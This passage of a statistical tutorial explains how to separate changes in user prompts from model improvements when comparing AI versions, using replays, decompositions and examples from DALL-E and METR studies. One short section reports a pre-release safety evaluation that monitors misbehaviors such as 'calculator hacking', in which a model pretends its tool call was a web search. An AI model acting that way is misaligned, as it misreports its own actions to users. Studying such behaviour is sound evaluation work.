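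Adjusting for length is reasonable when the grader is suspected of rewarding length for its own sake. Dubois and colleagues could move the baseline model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by telling it to be concise or detailed. After the adjustment, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the correlation between the ranking of models and human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is fairly good evidence that the adjustment makes this automatic grader harder to game.

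However, Li and colleagues point out that when a model explains its reasoning step by step, the explanation can improve the answer as well as lengthen it. The regression can't separate the effect of the extra words on votes from the effect of the better reasoning, so it may attribute to style an effect that came from substance. The effect of style also varies with the task. According to Arena's changelog, the site went back to unadjusted ratings for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the adjustment to emojis and emotional tone, and each such addition removes the effect of another part of the model's behavior from the adjusted rating.

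Han found that adjusting for response length can give a badly misleading result. The style training had made answers much shorter and cut the rate at which the model gave required investment warnings, such as the risk of losing principal, by about 22 percentage points. When Han added response length to a regression, the estimated effect of the training changed sign, suggesting that it had made warnings more likely. Han rejected that result and instead ran an experiment, telling both versions how long their answers should be. At 400 and 800 characters, the retrained model was still 3 to 5 points less likely to give a warning. At 100 and 200 characters, there was no clear difference. Both versions received the same instruction, so the target length was a feature of the prompt, unlike the actual length of an answer.

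## Running the same prompts through both versions

When two versions answered different prompts but the evaluator can still run both, the evaluator can measure the counterfactual mean instead of estimating it. In the three-category example, the company would save the prompts that users sent before and after the release, then run each version on both sets.

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
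| Old version | 74% | 64% |
| New version | 80.4% | 73% |

The company already has two of the four scores, 74 for the old version on the old prompts and 73 for the new version on the new prompts. Each of the other two takes one replay. Running the new prompts through the old version gives a score of 64. Changing the prompts first (74 to 64) and then the model (64 to 73) gives the split with the old version as the reference, −10.0 for the prompts and +9.0 for the model. Running the old prompts through the new version gives a score of 80.4. Changing the model first (74 to 80.4) and then the prompts (80.4 to 73) gives the split with the new version as the reference, +6.4 for the model and −7.4 for the prompts. The four scores together also give the interaction, 74 + 73 − 64 − 80.4 = 2.6.

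A replay doesn't require anyone to sort the prompts into kinds. If the new coding problems are harder in a way nobody recorded, the old version will also do worse on them in the replay, so the extra difficulty will count as a change in the prompts, not as a fault in the model.

The two parts differ in precision. The model part compares two versions on the same prompts, so the paired standard error applies, but the prompt part compares two different sets of prompts, so pairing can't reduce its error. Suppose each set has 1,000 prompts, and on the new set the new version passes 170 that the old version failed and fails 80 that the old version passed. The standard error is then about 1.6 points for the model's +9.0 and 2.1 points for the prompts' −10.0.

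### Prompts written for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) filled in all four cells for OpenAI's image generators DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 to find out how much of the gain from a better model comes from people writing different prompts for it.

In the first of two experiments, 1,893 participants each tried to copy a target image. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model and one of 15 targets, without telling them which model it was. Participants had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of their $4 fee. The models had no memory of earlier prompts. Of three similarly sized groups, one used DALL-E 2, another used DALL-E 3, and the last used DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting. The replay covers the first two groups.

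The score was the similarity between the generated image and the target, measured with CLIP, a neural network that represents images as lists of numbers. The same prompt can produce different images, so the researchers averaged the similarity over ten images per prompt.

In the second experiment, 1,857 participants designed logos from short briefs, such as one for a Vermont brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. Because the logos had no target to match, a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, picked the better logo in nearly 21 million pairs. A Bradley-Terry regression, as used on Chatbot Arena, then estimated each logo's strength from these choices.

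| Prompts written for | Prompts run on | Copying an image | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.748 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 | −0.0125 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 | +0.8075 |

All figures are differences from the first row. In the copying task, the total gain of 0.0164 is small in absolute terms, about 0.19 standard deviations. The formula that Jahani and colleagues use changes the model first and keeps the old prompts, so the new version is the reference. The model accounts for 0.0084, or 51% of the gain, and the changed prompts for 0.0079, or 48%. (The parts don't quite add up because each figure comes from its own regression.)

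Changing the prompts before the model gives a very different answer. When run on DALL-E 2, prompts written for DALL-E 3 did only 0.0020 better than the old ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That leaves 0.0144, or 88% of the gain, for the model. The headline finding that users' adaptation supplied about half the improvement therefore holds only when the prompts are compared on DALL-E 3. Jahani and colleagues take the asymmetry to mean that better prompts help only if the model can act on them, which seems right. DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the older model apparently couldn't use the extra detail.

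In the logo task, the order hardly matters. The model accounts for 0.748 of the total of 0.8075, or 93%, and the changed prompts account for the other 0.0577, or 7%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet DALL-E 3 users had lengthened their prompts by almost the same proportion as in the copying task, 24.7%, so a visible change in the prompts is poor evidence that the prompts changed the score. The logo result depends on the judgments of one small language model. The researchers also tried human raters, who often disagreed too much to provide a stable standard.

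Random assignment gave both groups nearly the same mix of target images, so an evaluator who recorded only the target would find an explained part of about zero and attribute the whole 0.0164 to the model. But the two groups wrote their prompts differently, and the replay captured the effect of that difference without anyone having to define a feature for it.

### Why the original outputs need rerunning

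Participants in the copying task wrote their prompts in December 2023, but the replays took place in March and June 2024. A company can change a model without changing its name. If the researchers had compared new replays with the images from December, they could have mistaken such a change for an effect of the model or the prompts. They therefore regenerated the images for the original combinations, so all four cells came from the same period. This also removed a difference in software, because participants had used OpenAI's own interface and the replays went through Microsoft's Azure service. The logo replays began within days of the experiment, so the researchers judged that they could skip this step.

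Even so, some prompts no longer worked because OpenAI had since updated its content filters. The researchers resubmitted each blocked prompt up to 50 times and dropped it from the analysis if it still hadn't produced ten images, which removed 343 prompts across the three groups. As with unfinished runs, dropping a prompt from only one cell would have changed the prompt mix.

It isn't always obvious what counts as the prompt. By default, DALL-E 3 passed each prompt to GPT-4, which rewrote it before any image was made. For the main comparison, the researchers added a hidden instruction to leave the prompts unchanged, but GPT-4 still altered 59% of them. In the group where GPT-4 rewrote freely, DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 in the copying task shrank by 58%. If users can't turn off such rewriting, it makes sense to treat it as part of the version and start the replay from what the user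 typed.

### Replaying ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI does something similar with real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. It builds on a December 2025 post about "production evaluations" by three of the team.

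Running the old prompts through the new version gives the only counterfactual score available before a release, because users haven't yet sent the new version any prompts. Using that score as a forecast assumes that users will keep sending similar prompts. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates of misbehavior had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

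After the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers also replayed it on prompts from its own production traffic. This let them separate two sources of error:

- The effect of the changed prompts is the difference between GPT-5.4's replayed rates on prompts from GPT-5.2's time and on prompts from its own.
- The effect of the replay environment is the difference between GPT-5.4's replayed rate on its own prompts and its actual rate in production.

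The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate in production was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from the replay environment. Without those errors, the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5.

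The same problem can distort a decomposition. If the 80.4 in the three-category example came from a replay and the 73 came from production, any error the replay introduced would be included in the −7.4 points that the evaluator attributes to the prompts. Running the new version on its own prompts in the replay system should give about 73 again. If it doesn't, the evaluator should take all four scores from the replay system, as Jahani and colleagues did.

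The choice of period matters too. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehavior often varied more within the life of one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of this. They suspect they should have used only the most recent conversations.

### Later turns, tools and privacy

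A replayed conversation has a fixed history, including the old version's earlier replies, so the replay measures only the new version's next reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That result is reassuring if the score is the rate of misbehavior per reply, but less so if it depends on whether a user eventually gets a working program.

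Simulated users can keep a conversation going, but they don't behave quite like real ones, and this itself changes the prompt mix. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, simulated conversations had substantially more turns than real ones and substantially more words from users.

Agents that use tools are even harder to replay, because files and web services change after the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to guessing, once the simulator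 had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

Privacy rules restrict which prompts an evaluator may replay. The ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from developers' applications and conversations with attached files. If business users send more long tasks than other people, a replay of the remaining prompts will underrepresent long tasks.

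Outsiders usually can't get such logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. When used to rank two models, they were right 63.9% of the time, a little better than chance.

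### Random assignment during a rollout

While both versions are in service, the company can randomly assign users to them and compare the scores. Both groups write their prompts in the same weeks, so a holiday or news event affects both. The company doesn't need to replay prompts, and conversations can run to their natural end.

The comparison measures different things depending on whether the company assigns users or conversations to a version. If each user stays with one version, the difference between the groups includes any change in how people write for that version. In the copying task, this difference is the total of 0.0164. If the company assigns each new conversation at random, users have little chance to adapt to either version, and the difference is close to the effect of the model alone on the current prompt mix. A company that assigns users and also replays their prompts can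 measure both, as Jahani and colleagues did.

A gradual release isn't random by default. If paying customers or volunteers get the new version first, their prompts probably differ from everyone else's. Releases may also move too quickly to show how users adapt to the new version. For changes to the prompts inside an application, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends exposing 5–10% of traffic at first and monitoring it for 24 to 48 hours. That is long enough to catch a serious fault, but users may take weeks to discover what a better model can do.

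The evidence for such a delay comes from the coding tool Cursor. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) describes a study of developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, when Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were released. Developers first used the better models for more work of the same difficulty, then moved on to more complex tasks after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, low-complexity messages increased by 22% and high-complexity messages by 68%. The study had no comparison group that kept the older models, so some of the shift may have happened without the new models.

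Habits limit how much people adapt. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 WildChat sessions and found that users settle on their own ways of phrasing requests within a few conversations. But users began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. To measure the whole effect of a release, a company would have to keep a random group of users on the old version for perhaps two months, and those users might reasonably object.

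### When the test itself changes

Evaluators also change the mix by revising their tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon," the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded METR's task set from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

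Only 14 of the 33 models with old estimates got new ones. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the harness, or had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. For two of the models that it did re-estimate, the results make a two-by-two table in minutes:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
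| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |

Time horizons grow exponentially, so ratios are more informative than differences. GPT-5's horizon is 16 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones. Comparing the old published figure for GPT-4 with the new one for GPT-5 gives a ratio of 25, which is wrong for both sets. The revision multiplied GPT-5's horizon by 1.55 and GPT-4's by 0.42, so changing the test appears to lengthen horizons if GPT-5 is the reference and shorten them if GPT-4 is. Some of this may be noise, since the 95% interval for GPT-5 on the new tasks runs from 117 to 480 minutes. But the overall trend also changed. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days by the old estimates and every 131 days by the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

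METR had changed its test software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, developed by the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Under Inspect, o3's estimate fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. In paired tests, two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under Vivaria. When METR ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, the estimates were almost identical (116 and 119 minutes for o3). METR concluded that the software accounted for a fairly small share of the changes.

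Scores can change even when the tasks, software and models stay the same. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the statistical analysis lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and those for earlier models by less. An evaluator should therefore recalculate old scores with the current analysis before comparing them with new ones. METR has since changed the tasks again, adding much longer and more open-ended ones in its November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

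### Linking two tests through shared items

If the evaluator can't run the old version on the new test, they can still compare the two versions item by item on the items that appear in both tests. METR's two sets, for example, share 102 unchanged tasks. Extending the result to the rest of the test requires an assumption about how performance on the shared items relates to performance on the others.

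The usual assumption comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human tests. The simplest member gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty:

chance of a correct answer = logistic(ability − difficulty)

The difference between two models' abilities is then the same on every item, if we measure it in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose that the three-category company's tests share only coding problems, on which the old version scores 70% and the new one 78%. In log-odds these are 0.85 and 1.27, a difference of 0.42. The new version's overall score of 73% on the new test is 0.99 in log-odds. Subtracting 0.42 leaves 0.57, which converts back to 64%, the score that a replay would have given. (This shortcut treats the whole test as if every item were equally hard.)

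The match is partly luck, because coding is the category with a middling improvement. If the shared items were all simple questions, on which the new version improved least, the same calculation would give the old version 68% on the new test. If they were all long tasks, it would give 60%. The shared items therefore need a mix of kinds and difficulty similar to that of the whole test. They have also been in use the longest, so they are the most likely to have leaked into the new version's training data, which would exaggerate its improvement.

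A full analysis estimates a separate difficulty for every item, which takes results from many models. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, notes that this is generally infeasible for someone tracking a single custom model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 26 AI systems and METR's 228 tasks. He found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time humans take rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but do get harder outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Two sets of tasks that take humans the same average time could still differ in difficulty for AI.

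### Cost and retired versions

Replaying short prompts is quick, but agent tasks can be slow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says a full evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The runs should take about a day, but restarts, repairs and checks for cheating typically extend the whole process to at least one to two weeks. For private tasks on open models, METR also has to find a provider that keeps no data. Grading can take more work than running the prompts. In the logo experiment, Jahani and colleagues generated only one image per prompt and model, because ten times as many images would have meant about a hundred times as many comparisons.

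A random sample of prompts is usually enough. If the new version gains 17% of the prompts and loses 8%, as in the calculation at the start of this section, about 2,400 prompts give the model part a standard error of one point.

It is best to run the new prompts on the old version before that version is retired. METR ran GPT-4-32k and o1-preview on its new tasks before the models were retired, even though it wasn't yet using the new test software for them. An evaluator who misses the chance can still run the new version on the old prompts, if they were kept, to get the score of 80.4 and the split based on it. The old version's 64% on the new prompts then has to be estimated by a regression on its recorded answers.

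## Estimating the split when the old version can no longer be run

Suppose the company retired the old version without replaying the new prompts on it. It still has 1,000 graded prompts from each period, drawn at random from its logs.

| Kind of prompt | Old version: prompts | Old version: successes | New version: prompts | New version: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 500 | 450 | 300 | 276 |
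| Coding | 300 | 210 | 300 | 234 |
| Long tasks | 200 | 80 | 400 | 220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | 1,000 | 730 |

The evaluator can estimate the split from these records in five steps:

1. Choose prompt features that were fixed before the model answered, and label the prompts from both periods in the same way.
2. Decide between a table of categories and a regression.
3. Calculate the table's success rates, or fit the regression, separately for each version.
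4. Apply one version's rates or coefficients to the other version's prompts. The average prediction is the counterfactual mean.
5. Compute the explained and unexplained parts, and check that they add up to the difference in scores.

With a table, the last three steps use the same arithmetic as before. Applying the old version's success rates to the new prompts gives a counterfactual mean of 64%, so the explained part is −10.0 points and the unexplained part is +9.0 points.

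The check in step 5 catches arithmetic mistakes, such as dropping unlabeled prompts from one calculation but not from another. It can't show that the features were well chosen. An evaluator who used no features would get an explained part of 0 and an unexplained part of −1.0, which also add up to the total. The check is also useless if the evaluator gets the unexplained part by subtracting the explained part from the total, because the two parts then always add up.

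### Choosing and labeling the features

A suitable feature can be determined by reading the prompt alone, such as its topic, language or length, or whether it contains code. The number of tools the model called and whether the user complained afterwards are unsuitable because, like response length, they depend on the version. Economists have the same problem when they study wages. Fortin and colleagues note that some studies, such as one by Neal and Johnson, use only characteristics that people have before they enter the labor market.

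A feature can be useful for estimating the split even if it doesn't cause success or failure. In an example from Fortin and colleagues, ability and education are related, so a wage regression that omits ability misestimates the effect of education. The split is still valid if ability and education are related in the same way in both groups. Similarly, long prompts may fail more often only because people with hard problems write more. Length can then stand in for difficulty, as long as the two are related in the same way in both periods. That relationship would change if users of the new version began pasting in whole documents with easy questions about them.

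In practice a language model will usually do the labeling. The evaluator should give it the prompt without the answer, because an answer full of code could cause an ambiguous prompt to be labeled as coding. Both periods should be labeled in one batch, with the same classifier and instructions, and the prompts should be shuffled so that their order doesn't reveal which period they come from. Reusing labels saved at the time is risky if the classifier has changed since. Reusing saved grades is risky for the same reason, but if the old answers are on file, the current grader can mark them again even though the model that wrote them is gone.

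It is best to settle the list of features before calculating any split. Otherwise it is tempting to keep adding features until the new version looks good.

### A table or a regression

For the three kinds of prompt, a regression with an indicator for every category gives the same split as the table, because each coefficient is the success rate in its category. With two or more features, the regression needs an indicator for every combination of categories, or cell. Many regressions instead use a separate set of indicators for each feature and add up the effects, which can give a different split. In this constructed example, the old version is much worse at coding prompts in languages other than English than either feature alone would suggest.

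| Cell | Share, old | Share, new | Old version's success rate | Prediction from adding effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, simple | 25% | 20% | 90% | 97.5% |
| English, coding | 25% | 20% | 80% | 72.5% |
| Other language, simple | 25% | 20% | 80% | 72.5% |
| Other language, coding | 25% | 40% | 40% | 47.5% |

The old version's score is 72.5%. Its success rates in the four cells give a counterfactual mean of 66.0% and an explained part of −6.5 points. The additive regression subtracts 25 points for coding and 25 for another language, even when a prompt has both features. Its counterfactual mean is 67.5%, so the explained part is −5.0 points and the other −1.5 points go into the unexplained part. Adding an interaction term for coding prompts in other languages would give the regression four coefficients for four cells, and the two methods would agree.

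The table is safer when every cell has plenty of prompts from both periods. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that it also requires only proportions and rates, not individual records, which can help when there are privacy concerns. A company that deleted its users' prompts but kept the counts at the start of this section could still calculate the split. When many cells are small, an additive regression gives steadier estimates because it pools information across them, but it risks errors like the 1.5 points above.

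Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, applied both methods to the same set of about 9.4 million American job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They used language models to list the tasks in each posting and rate how far generative AI could speed them up, which gave the posting an exposure score between 0 and 1. Average exposure fell from 0.404 before the arrival of GPT tools to 0.389 afterwards, a change of −0.015. In the regression, changes in the kinds of jobs posted account for −0.010 of this, and the remaining −0.005 is unexplained.

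Their table sorts postings by occupation, industry and seniority, and has 25,349 cells. In the table, the changing mix of jobs accounts for 52% of the movement since the third quarter of 2023, changes within cells for 39%, and the interaction for 9%. In the regression, the mix accounts for two thirds. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the table compares each quarter with 2021 and the regression compares two long periods. The results would differ even if the periods matched, because the regression adds up about 1,000 coefficients and includes features that the table leaves out, such as location and remote work. Wang and colleagues note that the regression's explained part would closely match the table's if the regression had an indicator for each of the same cells.

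### Adding prompt length

The table at the start of this section treats all long tasks as equally hard. Suppose the company also recorded each prompt's length, and that users wrote longer prompts after the release.

| Kind of prompt | Average length, old prompts | Average length, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 100 words | 100 words |
| Coding | 300 words | 400 words |
| Long tasks | 500 words | 800 words |

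The evaluator fits a regression for each version with an indicator for each kind of prompt and a single coefficient for length, in hundreds of words:

old version: 92 × simple + 76 × coding + 50 × long task − 2 × length

new version: 93 × simple + 82 × coding + 63 × long task − 1 × length

Each regression reproduces its version's success rates at the average lengths of that version's prompts. For long tasks, this gives 50 − 2 × 5 = 40% for the old version and 63 − 1 × 8 = 55% for the new one.

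Applying the old version's regression to the new prompts gives 90% for simple questions, 76 − 2 × 4 = 68% for coding and 50 − 2 × 8 = 34% for long tasks. The counterfactual mean is

0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 68 + 0.4 × 34 = 61%

The explained part is now 61 − 74 = −13.0 points and the unexplained part is 73 − 61 = +12.0. Without accounting for length, they were −10.0 and +9.0. The table used a 40% success rate for the old version on the new long tasks, but these were 300 words longer on average, and the old version lost 2 points for every extra hundred words. The table therefore understated the new version's improvement by 3 points.

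The general formula gives the same result. The share of simple questions fell by 0.20 and the share of long tasks rose by 0.20, which contributes −0.20 × 92 + 0.20 × 50 = −8.4 points. Average length over all prompts rose from 240 to 470 words, which contributes 2.3 × (−2) = −4.6. Together they make −13.0. (How much of this belongs to any single category is a harder question.)

The 34% estimate depends on the old version having answered some long tasks of around 800 words. It also assumes that the success rate falls in a straight line as length increases. This can't hold at every length, because the line predicts a success rate below zero for long tasks of more than 2,500 words. A table of success rates by length band avoids this assumption but needs more prompts.

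### Do the features predict the score?

A feature can affect the explained part only if it predicts success and its average differs between the periods. The usual measure of how well the features predict success is R², the share of the variation in individual results that the regression accounts for.

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, report 72% for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B, two open models. They tested each model on 8,192 prompts ending in the sum "3+2=". The prompts covered every combination of ten worked examples, five of them wrong, and at most one of seven short texts, most of them instructions. The outcome was the probability that the model's next token would be "5", divided by the same probability when the prompt was the sum alone. The regression had an indicator for each of the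 17 examples and texts.

These figures show that parts of a prompt can predict a model's performance well under controlled conditions, but predictions this good are unlikely with production logs. Lauziere and colleagues built their prompts from the same 17 components they used in the regression, so nothing else about the prompts could vary, whereas users' prompts differ in many ways that nobody has labeled. They also measured a probability rather than a right-or-wrong grade, which depends partly on luck that no feature can predict.

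In the three-category example, the kind of prompt accounts for only 19% of the variation in the old version's results and 12% in the new version's (the R²). The split is still exactly right, because prompts of the same kind are equally hard in both periods. Unpredictable differences between individual prompts average out over a thousand prompts. A difference in difficulty between the two periods that the features miss would make the split wrong, but R² doesn't measure that.

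A high R² doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for a particular kind of prompt either. In the arithmetic study, the outcome is 1 by definition when the prompt is the sum alone, but the regression predicts 1.6 for Mistral-7B and 3.3 for GPT-OSS-20B. If a new mix consisted mostly of such prompts, a counterfactual mean from that regression would be badly wrong.

The study does support fitting the regression separately for each version. Adding "Pretend you're a math expert" raised the predicted outcome by 0.045 for Mistral-7B and lowered it by 3.057 for GPT-OSS-20B. Two successive versions of one model probably differ less than these unrelated models do, but using a single set of coefficients for both versions would hide any difference.

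A more useful test decomposes the score difference between two months when the same version was in service. The model didn't change, so the unexplained part should be close to zero. If it is −3 points, either the prompts got harder in a way the features miss or something else changed, such as the system prompt. An unexplained part of that size between two versions would then be weak evidence about the model. The test works best if the prompt mix changed noticeably between the two months, since otherwise even poor features would pass.

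### Mislabeled prompts

Labeling errors move part of the mix effect into the unexplained part, even when the classifier makes them at the same rate in both periods. Suppose that it labels 10% of simple questions as long tasks and 10% of long tasks as simple questions, regardless of whether the model succeeded. The old version's records then look like this:

| | True share, old | Labeled share, old | True share, new | Labeled share, new | True success rate, old version | Success rate by label, old version |
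|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 50% | 47% | 30% | 31% | 90% | 87.9% |
| Coding | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Long tasks | 20% | 23% | 40% | 39% | 40% | 50.9% |

The measured shift from simple questions to long tasks is 16 percentage points instead of 20. The measured gap between the old version's success rates on them is 37 points instead of 50, because each label covers a mixture of the two prompt types. Both errors shrink the explained part, which becomes 0.16 × (−37) = −5.9 points instead of −10.0. The unexplained part becomes +4.9 points instead of +9.0, so a 10% error rate in the labels understates the model's improvement by about 4 points.

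Epidemiologists face the same problem when they adjust for a badly measured factor. *Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking*, a review of studies that try to adjust for differences between vapers and other people, cites a warning that even a 10% error rate can prevent adequate control. The bias can also make the new version look better than it is. If the prompts had become easier, the same labeling errors would have attributed part of the resulting gain to the model. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* likewise found that error in an adjusting variable can push the estimated effect towards zero or away from it.

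The evaluator can correct for this by checking a random sample of labels by hand. If S is the true share of simple questions in the old period, the classifier applies that label to 90% of them and to 10% of long tasks. The two kinds make up 70% of prompts, so

0.47 = 0.9 × S + 0.1 × (0.70 − S), which gives S = 0.50

The same calculation works for successes. Of its 1,000 prompts, the old version succeeded on 413 labeled as simple questions and 117 labeled as long tasks. Solving the equation again gives 450 successes on prompts that were truly simple questions, which is 90% of 500. The correction assumes that the classifier is no more likely to mislabel a prompt if the model failed on it. That may be wrong, because a confusing prompt could lead both the classifier and the model to make mistakes. The hand check should therefore cover successes and failures from both periods.

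### Standard errors

The two parts are estimates, and both would come out differently with another 1,000 prompts from each period. Jann found it "astonishing" how little attention researchers had paid to this uncertainty, and noted that most published decompositions gave no standard errors.

The +6.4 points for the model, with the new version as the reference, are a good place to start. This estimate is the sum of the improvements on each kind of prompt, weighted by the old shares. Treat those shares as fixed for now. A success rate of r% measured on n prompts has a variance of r × (100 − r) / n, in squared percentage points:

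| Kind of prompt | Variance, old version | Variance, new version | Old share squared | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 90 × 10 / 500 = 1.80 | 92 × 8 / 300 = 2.45 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| Coding | 70 × 30 / 300 = 7.00 | 78 × 22 / 300 = 5.72 | 0.09 | 1.14 |
| Long tasks | 40 × 60 / 200 = 12.00 | 55 × 45 / 400 = 6.19 | 0.04 | 0.73 |

Each contribution is the sum of the two variances times the squared share. The total is 2.94, and its square root gives a standard error of 1.7 points. The difference between the two overall scores has a slightly larger one:

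√(74 × 26 / 1,000 + 73 × 27 / 1,000) ≈ 2.0 points

The 95% interval for the difference in scores therefore runs from −4.9 to +2.9 points, which doesn't show whether anything changed. The interval for the model's improvement runs from about 3.0 to 9.8 points, so the decomposition detects an improvement that the scores alone don't reveal.

With a regression, the calculation is similar. If the feature averages are fixed, both parts are linear functions of the estimated coefficients, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes, so their standard errors follow directly from the coefficients' variances and covariances. But the logs are a sample, and another sample would contain a slightly different mix. Jann's formulas add this source of error. In the three-category example, with d for the improvement on a kind of prompt, the addition to the variance of the model part is

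[Σ w₀ × d² − (Σ w₀ × d)²] / 1,000 = (66.2 − 41.0) / 1,000 ≈ 0.03

That barely changes the standard error, because the improvements of 2, 8 and 15 points aren't very different from one another. The mix part is more sensitive to small errors in the shares, because it multiplies the change in shares by the success rates themselves, which range from 55 to 92%. Jann expects the same pattern in most applications.

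| | Estimate | Standard error, mix fixed | Standard error, mix sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, new version as reference | −7.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Model, new version as reference | +6.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Mix, old version as reference | −10.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Model, old version as reference | +9.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Difference in scores | −1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Treating the mix as fixed makes sense if the evaluator chose it, for example by setting a quota for each kind of prompt, or if the logs cover all the traffic of interest. If the two samples represent wider traffic, the last column is the right one. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, notes that a similar choice can change a conclusion, because two models may differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

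Stored logs give a less precise estimate of the model effect than a replay does. In the earlier replay example, the standard error of the +9.0 was only 1.6 points because both versions answered the same prompts. Here it is 2.1, and reducing it to one point would take about 4,500 prompts from each period, instead of 2,400 with a replay. The mix effect of −10.0 appears more precise than in the replay, with a standard error of 1.2 instead of 2.1. But that precision depends on the assumption that prompts of the same kind are equally hard in both periods, and a replay doesn't need that assumption.

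### Users who send many prompts

The calculations so far assume that every prompt is independent, but one person may send dozens of similar ones. Suppose that each sample has 100 users with ten prompts each, and that one user's results have a correlation of 0.2 even after allowing for the kind of prompt. A standard approximation multiplies the variance by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The standard error of the +6.4 then rises from 1.7 to about 2.9 points, and the 95% interval widens to between 0.8 and 12.0. Jann's software for the statistics program Stata can adjust for such clusters, as can a newer command that Jann (2024) presented at a Stata conference.

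Some people will also have used both versions, so the two samples are not independent, although the simple formulas assume they are. The easiest way to deal with all of this is to estimate the standard error with the bootstrap. Hlavac describes the procedure used in *oaxaca*, a package for the statistics language R. The program draws many new samples from the data with replacement, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the decomposition for each sample and uses the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

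The package draws 100 bootstrap samples by default, which is enough for a rough standard error, but 1,000 or more would be better for a confidence interval. If users send several prompts each, the evaluator should draw whole users instead of single prompts and keep each user's prompts from both periods together. Each round has to recalculate the shares as well as the success rates or coefficients, because otherwise the bootstrap treats the mix as fixed.

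Resampling the logs doesn't account for labeling errors, because each prompt keeps the same label in every round. An evaluator who has used a hand-checked sample to correct the labels should resample that sample too. If it has only 100 prompts and the estimated error rate is 10%, the true rate could easily be 5% or 16%, which would change the correction to the split.

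## Checking overlap and moving beyond straight lines

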